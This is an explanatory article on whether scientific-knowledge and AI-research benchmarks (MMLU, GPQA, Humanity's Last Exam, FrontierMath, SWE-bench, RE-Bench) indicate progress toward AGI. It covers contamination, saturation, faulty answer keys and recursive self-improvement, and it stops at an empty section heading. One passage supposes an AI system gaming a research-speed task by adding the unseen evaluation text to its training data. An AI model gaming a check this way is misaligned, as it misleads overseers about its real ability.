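# Scientific-Knowledge and Self-Improvement Benchmarks as Indicators of Progress toward AGI

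## What benchmarks, research automation and AGI forecasts are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Forecasters use these scores as evidence of how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work.

Much of that argument rests on two kinds of test. Knowledge benchmarks consist of short, checkable questions that require expert training in a subject such as chemistry. Self-improvement benchmarks consist of AI research and engineering tasks. They interest forecasters because a system that does such work well could help build its successor. Nobody can observe the distance to AGI directly, so a score on either kind of test is at best an indicator, a measurable stand-in for that distance.

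### How benchmarks produce scores

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT. They describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. Exact matching takes little effort, and 81.3% of the benchmarks use it at least in part. Only 13.0% use human graders, and fewer than a tenth set complete real-world tasks.

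A score is also an estimate based on a sample of questions. If a system answers a fraction *s* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). On a 200-question test, a score of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a system that scores 92% may be no better. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

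This matters most near the top of the scale, where benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best systems score so high and so close together that the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. Values near 1 mean that the leading systems are indistinguishable. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7 or more.

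That count depends a good deal on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use √*n* instead of *n* to stop very large tests from dominating. For a 400-question test whose top five systems score between 92% and 95%, the index is 0.86 with √*n* and 0.05 with *n*. The benchmarks rank in almost the same order of saturation under both rules, but only 18.3% stay in the same one of five bands. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so a test on which every leading system scores 30% can be rated highly saturated.

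When benchmark scores level off at 95%, a forecaster can't tell from the scores alone whether AI has stopped improving or the test has no room left for higher scores. Saturation can also mean that systems have mastered the task, which is real progress. Larger tests resisted saturation better. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to delay it, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) attributes it to web crawlers that pick up test files or blog posts discussing the questions, practice data that imitates the test, and developers who include the questions on purpose. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for it by comparing scores on original questions with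 scores on paraphrases. A system that has memorized the wording rather than learned the skill should do better on the originals. Models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions scored about 19 percentage points higher on the originals. Across 47 public models, however, the rankings on the two versions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997.

Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises the scores of most models about equally. The ranking would also be nearly identical if those models had memorized very little. Either way, the result is more useful to a buyer choosing between two models than to a forecaster, who tracks the rise in absolute scores.

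Scoring errors can do as much damage. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a system passes one if its code change satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark), such as a test that required a function name the problem description never mentioned. A system without prior knowledge of the fixes or tests could therefore be expected to score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, but contamination was pushing scores up, because models from three companies could reproduce some of the original fixes, or details of them, from memory.

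OpenAI told developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The pass rate of leading models on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the advice. Some flaws made correct solutions fail and others let incomplete ones pass, so it is hard to say what the 80.3% pass rate would have been on a sound test.

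### A knowledge question and a research task

Knowledge benchmarks contain questions like this invented one: "A yeast strain has a heat-sensitive defect in the COPII coat, a protein shell around certain transport vesicles. When the culture warms up, where do newly made secretory proteins accumulate? (a) The endoplasmic reticulum; (b) the Golgi apparatus; (c) the vacuole; (d) the cell surface." The answer is (a), because COPII vesicles carry proteins out of the endoplasmic reticulum. A cell biologist can answer in a few seconds, most other people would have to look it up, and random guesses are right 25% of the time. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has the same multiple-choice format.

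In a hypothetical task for a self-improvement benchmark, an AI system receives a program that trains a small language model on one graphics processor. The program takes 60 minutes to reduce the model's prediction error on unseen text to a set level. The system has eight hours to change the program so that it reaches that level faster. Its score is the original time divided by the new time, so a 40-minute run scores 1.5. To do well, the system has to find out which steps take the most time, guess at a fix, edit the code, run it, and judge whether a two-minute gain is real or noise. RE-Bench includes tasks of roughly this type.

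Both are verifiable tasks, meaning that a program can check success quickly and with little computation. Someone wrote down the answer to the yeast question before any system saw it, but nobody knows the shortest possible training time, so the research task has no obvious maximum score. The research task also leaves more room for cheating, because a system could add the unseen text to the training data and lower the error without improving the training method. Each attempt takes hours, which limits how many such tasks a benchmark can include.

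### What AI research consists of, and why automating it might compound

Speeding up a training program is only part of what AI researchers do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. The report divides the work between two roles. Research scientists choose problems, form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep the runs from crashing, fix bugs and assemble data. The skill that the scientists' work requires is called research taste. In the invented task above, the benchmark's designers have already exercised much of it by choosing the problem and the measure of success.

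Research automation has gone furthest in engineering. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), several leading AI companies report that AI now writes most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. How much this automation speeds up research is unclear.

Even if AI greatly speeds up part of a research project, the whole project may not go much faster. Suppose that coding and running experiments take 60 days of a 100-day project, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The project now takes 40 + 6 = 46 days, a little over twice as fast as before. Even if AI made the coding and the runs instantaneous, the project would still take 40 days, which is 2.5 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, which was first applied to computer hardware, speeding up a fraction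 *p* of the work by a factor *k* makes the whole project 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times as fast.

The argument for a much larger effect is that *p* can rise as better AI takes over more of the work and helps produce still better AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In the version that Toner and colleagues label an explosion, a productivity gain of perhaps 20% grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond. In the version they label a fizzle, automation also keeps spreading, but each round of research yields too little improvement to sustain the next. The outcome depends on how large each gain is relative to the one before. Suppose that AI gives an initial gain of 10%, and that every gain brings a further one *r* times as large. The gains then add up to 20% if *r* is 0.5, but have no limit if *r* is 1 or more. Nobody has measured *r* reliably, and a shortage of computing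 power could lower it however capable AI systems become.

The workshop participants did not resolve this disagreement, and Toner and colleagues doubt that data will resolve it in advance. Participants who expected rapid progress could treat any bottleneck as a temporary problem with tools, while those who expected a plateau could reply that AI had so far automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

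The idea of the loop goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". His better-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in organism.earth's collection of his quotations).

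"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine's ability to design a better one does not show that later improvements will be as large, or that design is what limits progress. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley of University College London objects that a self-improving system would also have to improve its training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world. AI researchers are split. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 about a modern form of the argument, that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

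In Good's scenario, the machine already outperforms people at everything when the intelligence explosion begins. In the current debate, the self-improvement loop could start earlier, with systems that do some AI research well but much else badly, and might itself lead to AGI, so a test of AI research can be relevant to a forecast of AGI.

### What counts as AGI

Forecasters who give different dates for AGI may be forecasting different things. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems on ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each weighted at 10%, using tests adapted from those designed for people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned nine of the ten points for general knowledge and none for long-term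 memory storage, the ability to keep learning. Under this definition, even a perfect score on general knowledge provides only a tenth of the points needed for AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more economic standard. It requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. Together, these answers imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050.

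A system could meet either definition and fail the other. A machine with the all-round abilities of an educated adult would score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure but would still be worse at tax law than a good tax lawyer. A machine that outperformed professionals in every office job but could not keep a musical beat would score below 100%, because rhythm is among the abilities on their list.

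Small changes in a question's wording can shift the forecast date by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The dates for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the researchers say they do not know what explains the gap. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date in mid-2026 was September 2027 for "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for "general" AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that he believed his company had already reached AGI, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

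### From a score to a date

An argument that begins with a knowledge score and ends with a year for AGI has to pass through four inferences.

1. The score reflects an ability. This fails if the system memorized the answers, or if the scoring rule rejects good work.
2. The ability carries over to research. This fails if a system can answer hard questions about biology, or about machine learning, and still cannot tell which experiment is worth running.
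3. Research ability speeds up AI progress. This fails if computing power, or some part of the work that AI does badly, sets the pace.
4. The speed-up implies a date. This fails if nobody knows how much progress remains, or if the progress goes in the wrong direction for the definition in use. AI that excels at AI research might still need years of data collection before it could do other jobs.

Any one of these inferences can fail while the others remain sound. A clean test may measure knowledge that is no use in research, and a real doubling of research speed can't be used to date AGI without an estimate of how much work remains. A failed inference removes evidence for the conclusion but doesn't disprove it, so AGI could arrive soon even if knowledge scores had never been a sign of it. Self-improvement benchmarks start further along the chain of inferences because the ability they test is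 already part of AI research. They still need the first inference, and they need the second wherever real research is messier than the test.

Psychologists have long used two terms that apply to these inferences. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A construct is a quantity that, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), nobody can measure directly the way one measures a person's height. Reasoning and research ability are both constructs. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts a later outcome. The first inference is a question of construct validity, and the other three depend on predictions.

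One check on construct validity is whether tests of the same ability agree with each other more than with tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 53 models and 56 benchmarks. For capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, the rankings often agreed as strongly across abilities as within them. This agreement could reflect a single general ability, which would support the hope that test performance carries over to research, or it could reflect differences in model size. The open models in the sample ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and with a range that wide, large models will beat small ones on almost any test.

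The same ambiguity affects predictive validity. Knowledge scores and research performance might rise together for years merely because both improve as developers train larger models on more data. The scores would then predict research performance well until developers began to train for one and neglect the other. AGI, on the stricter definitions, has also not been achieved yet, so researchers can check their indicators only against nearer outcomes, such as published discoveries or the pace of work inside AI companies.

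## Tests of scientific knowledge and what their scores show

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), the first widely used test of broad academic knowledge, consists of 15,908 four-choice exam questions that students collected from free online sources, including practice material for medical licensing exams. The questions span 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that crowdworkers without special training answered 34.5% correctly. It estimates expert-level accuracy at 89.8% by combining 95th-percentile results on the original exams with educated guesses where no such results existed.

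OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, while three smaller versions scored about 25%, no better than chance. Forecasters expected scores to reach 63.4% by June 2023, but DeepMind's Chinchilla passed that in March 2022 with 67.6%, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). By early 2025 leading models were above 90%, and researchers had already built harder tests.

### GPQA

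Biologists, physicists and chemists wrote the 448 four-choice questions of GPQA to be "Google-proof", meaning that a clever person from outside the field would fail them even with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the evidence for that label. People who had or were working toward a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognized afterwards. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, only nine points above chance, although they had unrestricted web access and spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question. This comparison does not show whether an AI system that can read hundreds of pages in that time could answer the questions by searching.

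One sample question in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a collection of test software hosted by the UK government, gives the lifetimes of two quantum states as 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. It asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist distinguish them clearly. A state that lasts for a time *t* has its energy blurred by roughly *ħ*/*t*, where *ħ* (the reduced Planck constant) is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. The blur for the shorter-lived state is therefore a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴, is larger. An outsider could do the arithmetic in a minute but would find it harder to discover that this is the relation to use.

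Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts tended to get right and most outsiders got wrong. Inspect Evals gives its human baseline as 69.7%, while labindex, a website that summarizes benchmarks, gives 81.3%. The 81.3% figure is probably too high, because it comes from the same experts whose answers helped decide which questions to include.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond in 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. By September 2026, the top three models in the *GPQA Diamond* results from Vals AI, an independent tester, were within a point of each other at about 95%, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

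### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) from questions that existing models could not answer. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. They first had to test each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question qualified only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions for human review.

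The remaining 2,500 questions cover more than 100 subjects, though 41% are in mathematics. About 24% are multiple choice with at least five options. The rest need a short exact answer, which another AI model compares with the answer key. Some questions require long chains of reasoning, and others require very obscure facts, such as how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports.

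When HLE launched in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of that year, but the record on February 12, 2026 was still 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The same article puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both with tools such as web search. HLE therefore still separates leading models, which GPQA barely does.

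### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original problems by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps all but twelve of them private. Tiers 1 to 3 have 295 problems, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 has 43 research-level problems. No human score exists for the full set, but in 2025 Epoch AI had teams of mathematicians and other subject experts attempt a sample of 23 problems. The average team solved about 19%, and all the teams together solved about 35%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest ones take days. A system can run Python while it works. It submits its answer as a short program, and a computer checks the output.

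That format lets Epoch AI grade very hard mathematics with little effort, but it excludes most proofs because the answer has to be an object such as a number or a formula. A system can also reach the right answer without being able to justify it.

Mathematicians designed the Tier 4 problems to take researchers days each. OpenAI lists scores of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Two of the 43 problems are public, and 97.6% corresponds to missing one of the 41 private problems, so the test can measure almost no further improvement.

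### What can raise a score without raising ability

Guessing is the easiest effect to correct for. If a system knows the answers to a fraction *k* of four-choice questions and picks at random on the rest, its score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. By this formula, GPT-4 knew about 19% of the answers on GPQA Diamond, where it scored 39%, and GPT-6 Astra knew about 95%, with a score of 96.3%. Guessing raised the early models' scores more than the later ones', so the raw scores understate the improvement. The formula is crude, because a system that can rule out two options guesses with better odds.

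On HLE, 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and blind guessing would get at most 20% of those right, for a total score of up to 4.8%. GPT-4o scored lower than that because it was one of the models used to screen the questions, which were accepted when those models answered them wrongly.

This kind of selection also makes scores rise without any progress. A model with a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly will fail about 700 of them. If the organizers keep only those 700, the model's score on the new test is zero by construction, but on a second try it will get about 210, or 30%, right. HLE required several models to fail each question, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. Phan and colleagues attribute the launch scores of the models used for filtering to this noise, and they warn against reading much into small changes near zero. Models not used for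 filtering also have an advantage, because nobody chose the questions for their particular mistakes. These effects cannot explain a rise to 65%, but the first few points of the rise should carry little weight in a forecast.

Search tools have a larger effect. Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE Full*, a collection of published scores from February 2026, lists several models twice, apparently once without tools and once with them.

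| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8% | 43.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.1% | 50.2% |

With tools, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, goes from last of these four to first. Scores with tools are legitimate, since looking things up is part of real research, but they measure a model together with its search software. A trend line that starts with 2025 scores without tools and ends with 2026 scores with them will be too steep. The source matters even for a single model. Claude Fable 5 scores 63.8% in OpenAI's table, where models had tools, and 55.5% in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* results.

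Phan and colleagues tried to remove HLE questions that a search could answer. They looked for questions that a model got right with search and wrong without it, checked these by hand and deleted those whose answers were easy to find. This filter was reasonable for the search models of early 2025, but it can't protect against pages written since, including pages about HLE itself.

This is contamination during the test rather than in training, and HLE is exposed to both because its 2,500 questions are public. The organizers hold back a private set to detect contamination, but Scale AI's leaderboard uses only the public questions. FrontierMath has a different weakness. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI paid for 300 of the problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. Anthropic has no such access, but its Claude Fable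 5.1 solved 36 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems. So privileged access is not the main reason scores are high, though it could have contributed to OpenAI's four-problem lead.

### Wrong answers in the answer keys

Errors in an answer key usually lower scores, and HLE's filter would have increased the share of questions with a wrong key. Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, 5% have a wrong key, and the models can answer 80% of the rest. The filter removes the 7,600 sound questions that the models answer correctly. It keeps nearly all 500 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Faulty questions then make up about 21% of the 2,400 that remain. Human reviewers could have caught such errors, but HLE did not require them to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

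FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for science, conducted the first prominent audit of Humanity's Last Exam. Using human reviewers and AI-assisted checks against the published literature, it judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

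Phan and colleagues ran their own audits, in which question writers could reply to objections. After revising problematic questions, they drew a new sample of 200 and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. In biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%. It rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, so much of the gap with FutureHouse comes from how disagreements are counted. Phan and colleagues defend the stricter rule on the grounds that reviewers sometimes missed a decisive old paper that a colleague knew about. That is a fair point, but question writers have an interest in defending their own answers.

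Physics looks similar. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) selected 99 text-only questions that required several steps of physical reasoning and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical reference answers.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026), by a team at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is the most thorough correction so far. Outside experts judged every question, answer and worked solution, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. Two separate teams proposed corrections to those that looked repairable, and in-house experts settled on the final versions of 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

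These counts overstate the effect on scores, because many revisions changed only the worked solution, which is not used in grading. Score changes are a better guide. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on all the text-only questions, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on those with a revised question or answer. If the whole 9.95-point gain came from these revised questions, where the gain was 38.04 points, they make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives about 26% for most of the other models.

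One of the corrected questions was about speculative decoding, in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked for the expected acceptance rate if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because of tiny numerical differences between chip routines. The algorithm's formula gives exactly 1, so a system that reasoned correctly lost the point.

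The corrected version may be biased toward the answers that current models tend to give. Questions drew attention when the models' answers conflicted strongly with the key, so errors that appeared in both were more likely to survive.

If a fraction *e* of a benchmark's answer keys is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores only 1 − *e*. With Phan and colleagues' figure of 15.4%, HLE has 385 faulty keys out of 2,500, which puts the ceiling at 2,115 questions, or 84.6%. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 65.0% corresponds to 1,625 questions. If all of those have correct keys, it has answered 77% of the questions with correct keys. If *e* is 26%, the ceiling drops to 74%, and the same score is 88% of the achievable maximum. The remaining headroom on HLE may therefore be about 20 points, or nine, rather than 35. Live Science's figure of 90% for human experts is above both ceilings,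 which makes it hard to accept unless experts tend to repeat the question writers' mistakes.

A system can score above the ceiling by matching wrong answer keys. According to labindex, Epoch AI has estimated that about 8% of the questions in GPQA Diamond may be invalid, which would be 16 of 198. GPT-6 Astra missed only about seven questions, so if the estimate is right, it matched the key on at least nine invalid ones. It may have guessed correctly or memorized the key, or the flaws may be mild enough that the intended answer is still obvious. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) suggests there are fewer bad questions. Its statistical check flagged six of 165, typically ones where weaker models answered almost at random and stronger models chose the same option, which the key marks wrong. A valid question with a tempting wrong option could produce the same pattern, so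 the flagged questions are not confirmed errors.

Even a test's own makers can greatly underestimate its error rate, as happened with FrontierMath. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be conservative, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A June update corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350. Some of the problems that had seemed out of reach for AI were faulty. Scores rose in the new version and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

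### Whether the classic format is finished

HLE was not meant to measure research ability, and correcting its answer key would not change that. Phan and colleagues write that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or AGI, because the test consists of structured academic problems. The submission rules required every question to have one unambiguous answer that its author already knew and prohibited open-ended questions, so the test could not cover research taste.

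Riemer and Peter (2026) argue in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* that a bar exam predicts competence in human lawyers because the understanding a person needs to pass carries over to the job, whereas a model's score measures only performance on the test. They attribute the rising HLE scores to developers cramming for the exam. The comparison with lawyers is a good reason not to assume that a test that predicts human competence also predicts a model's. But their explanation of the models' scores is too strong. Cramming for HLE would not explain why models also improved on private FrontierMath problems over the same period, and whether the ability extends to research can be measured.

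The other objection to these tests is that models have become too good for them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes a familiar type of benchmark with four features: the tasks are text-only, easy to grade, and short enough for human experts to complete within several hours, and the experts still outperform AI. The essay declares this type obsolete, with GPQA as its main example. It proposes giving up at least one of the four features, although the resulting tests would take more time and money to make.

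Adding images is the easiest change. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI systems to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%. The staff's informal trials suggest that people can do the task in well under half an hour. Longer tasks could include playing a series of card games in which a player should improve with practice, or writing a compiler that matches the ones programmers use. For work that is hard to grade, the essay suggests relying on people who already judge such work. For example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. The last option is to go beyond what human experts can do, with unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, or optimization tasks with no maximum score.

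Events since May support the diagnosis, because Tier 4 of FrontierMath also follows most of the recipe and scores on it are now close to the maximum. They give less support to the easiest of the remedies. The essay lists ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzle tests, among the multimodal formats with room to grow, but by September OpenAI had reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the latest version, using a test setup suited to its own models. HLE is a partial exception because scores on it can still rise, but some of the remaining gap is due to faulty answer keys, and some to questions about obscure facts that have little to do with reasoning.

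Epoch AI favors testing AI on complete, practical jobs but argues against relying on such tests alone, even if few short questions remain that models cannot answer. AI systems still fail at some of these jobs, and one possible reason is that they cannot reason through a problem that comes up along the way. A failed month-long project does not show whether the cause was bad reasoning, missing knowledge or a lost file. A reasoning test can isolate bad reasoning, provided that its makers can still find problems on which models struggle.

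## Whether knowledge scores go with scores on research tasks

There are two good reasons to expect knowledge scores to track research ability. First, research requires knowledge. A chemist who doesn't know how a reagent normally behaves can't plan a synthesis or notice when a reaction goes oddly. Second, models that score well on one test tend to score well on quite different ones. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Research tasks could follow the same pattern.

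The best reason to doubt that knowledge scores go with scores on research tasks is that research takes more than recall and short reasoning. Whoever writes an exam question has already chosen the problem, supplied the relevant details and made sure that an answer exists. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that has mastered such questions to a straight-A student, who may or may not become a great researcher.

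### Exam questions and research problems

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test from OpenAI, contains both kinds of task: 100 problems in the style of the international science olympiads, each with a short answer such as a formula, and 60 research problems that should take a specialist at least three to five hours. One research problem is to explain how altering certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-containing dye changes its electronic structure and reactivity. Another AI model grades each research answer against a ten-point rubric, and at least seven points count as success. GPT-5.2 solved 77% of the olympiad problems and 25% of the research problems.

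The 52-point gap depends on the pass mark, so it does not measure the share of ability that fails to carry over. Under the seven-point rule, a model that went from six points to seven on every research problem would go from a score of 0% to 100%. OpenAI also removed or rewrote problems that its own models handled well, and no people took the test for comparison. The order of the models is a little more informative. GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on the research problems and beat GPT-5.1, which was released between them. But with 60 problems, a score of 25% has a standard error of almost six percentage points, so this order could easily be noise.

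A cleaner comparison comes from running one model at different levels of effort. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-5.2 write more reasoning before it answered, its olympiad score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% and its research score from 18% to 25%. The model's stored knowledge was the same throughout. So something that helps with olympiad problems also helps with research problems, and it isn't extra knowledge. (OpenAI's o3 was an exception, with a slightly lower research score at high effort than at medium.)

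Song and colleagues found much the same with two DeepSeek models built on the same base. Their Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE) has 1,125 questions from 43 "scenarios", meaning steps that recur in real projects, such as working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, beat DeepSeek-V3.1 in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. On questions about whether a molecule satisfies a well-known rule of thumb for oral drugs, R1 scored 100% and V3.1 scored 65%.

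GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, but on the SDE's questions it scored only 60% in chemistry and physics, 69% in biology and 75% in materials science. Its scores varied even more between scenarios. It scored 85% at retrosynthesis (working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients for making it) and 23% at reading NMR spectra. The GPQA score alone could not have been used to predict which of these two tasks GPT-5 would do better.

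Models score lower on research tasks than on exams partly because less of the task has been prepared for them. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) updates LAB-Bench, a 2024 test of practical biology skills. The old version was multiple choice and supplied the relevant figure or DNA sequence. The new one has about 1,900 tasks, asks for written answers, and often requires the model to find the source. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points on the task types that both versions cover. Guessing among four options adds at most 25 points, so losing the chance to guess explains only part of the drop.

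The breakdown by format shows where the rest of the difference arose. Models read figures well when given the image, less well when given the whole paper, and worst when they had to find the paper first. They also did very badly when they had to fetch a DNA sequence from a database. These results don't compare models' knowledge with their research ability, because both versions consist of practical tasks. But they mean that a low score on a research task can reflect poor document handling in a model that understands the science well. Developers may be able to fix that with better tools.

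### Whole projects

Unlike most tests, the SDE connects its questions to eight complete projects. In each project, a model proposes a hypothesis, such as a molecule with a desired property, and a simulator or scoring program evaluates it. A selection rule keeps the promising hypotheses, and the model uses them to propose better ones.

Song and colleagues describe the results in six of the eight projects as similar to those on the related questions. The leading models were good at algebra questions and at recovering the equations behind a set of data. They were poor at questions about quantum information and condensed matter, and most of them failed to beat a simple evolutionary algorithm on a problem from that field.

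In the other two projects, the models' results did not match their scores on the related questions. In one, no model was good at predicting the basic properties of transition-metal complexes (molecules built around a metal atom), yet three models found the complex with the highest polarizability, out of 1.37 million candidates, within 100 suggestions. In the other, the leading models did well on questions about single reactions but could not put together valid multi-step syntheses. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, did best on that project.

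The way the projects work can explain both results. In the search for metal complexes, the model gets feedback after every round, so it can do well by noticing which changes help, even if it could not have predicted the values. In a synthesis, by contrast, one impossible step ruins the route. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a six-step route right only 0.85⁶ ≈ 38% of the time. A model that scores high on short questions can therefore still fail often on long chains of them. Song and colleagues tested only a handful of models on the projects, with a single search method, so the ranking of the models matters less than these two mechanisms.

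### Predicting what an experiment will find

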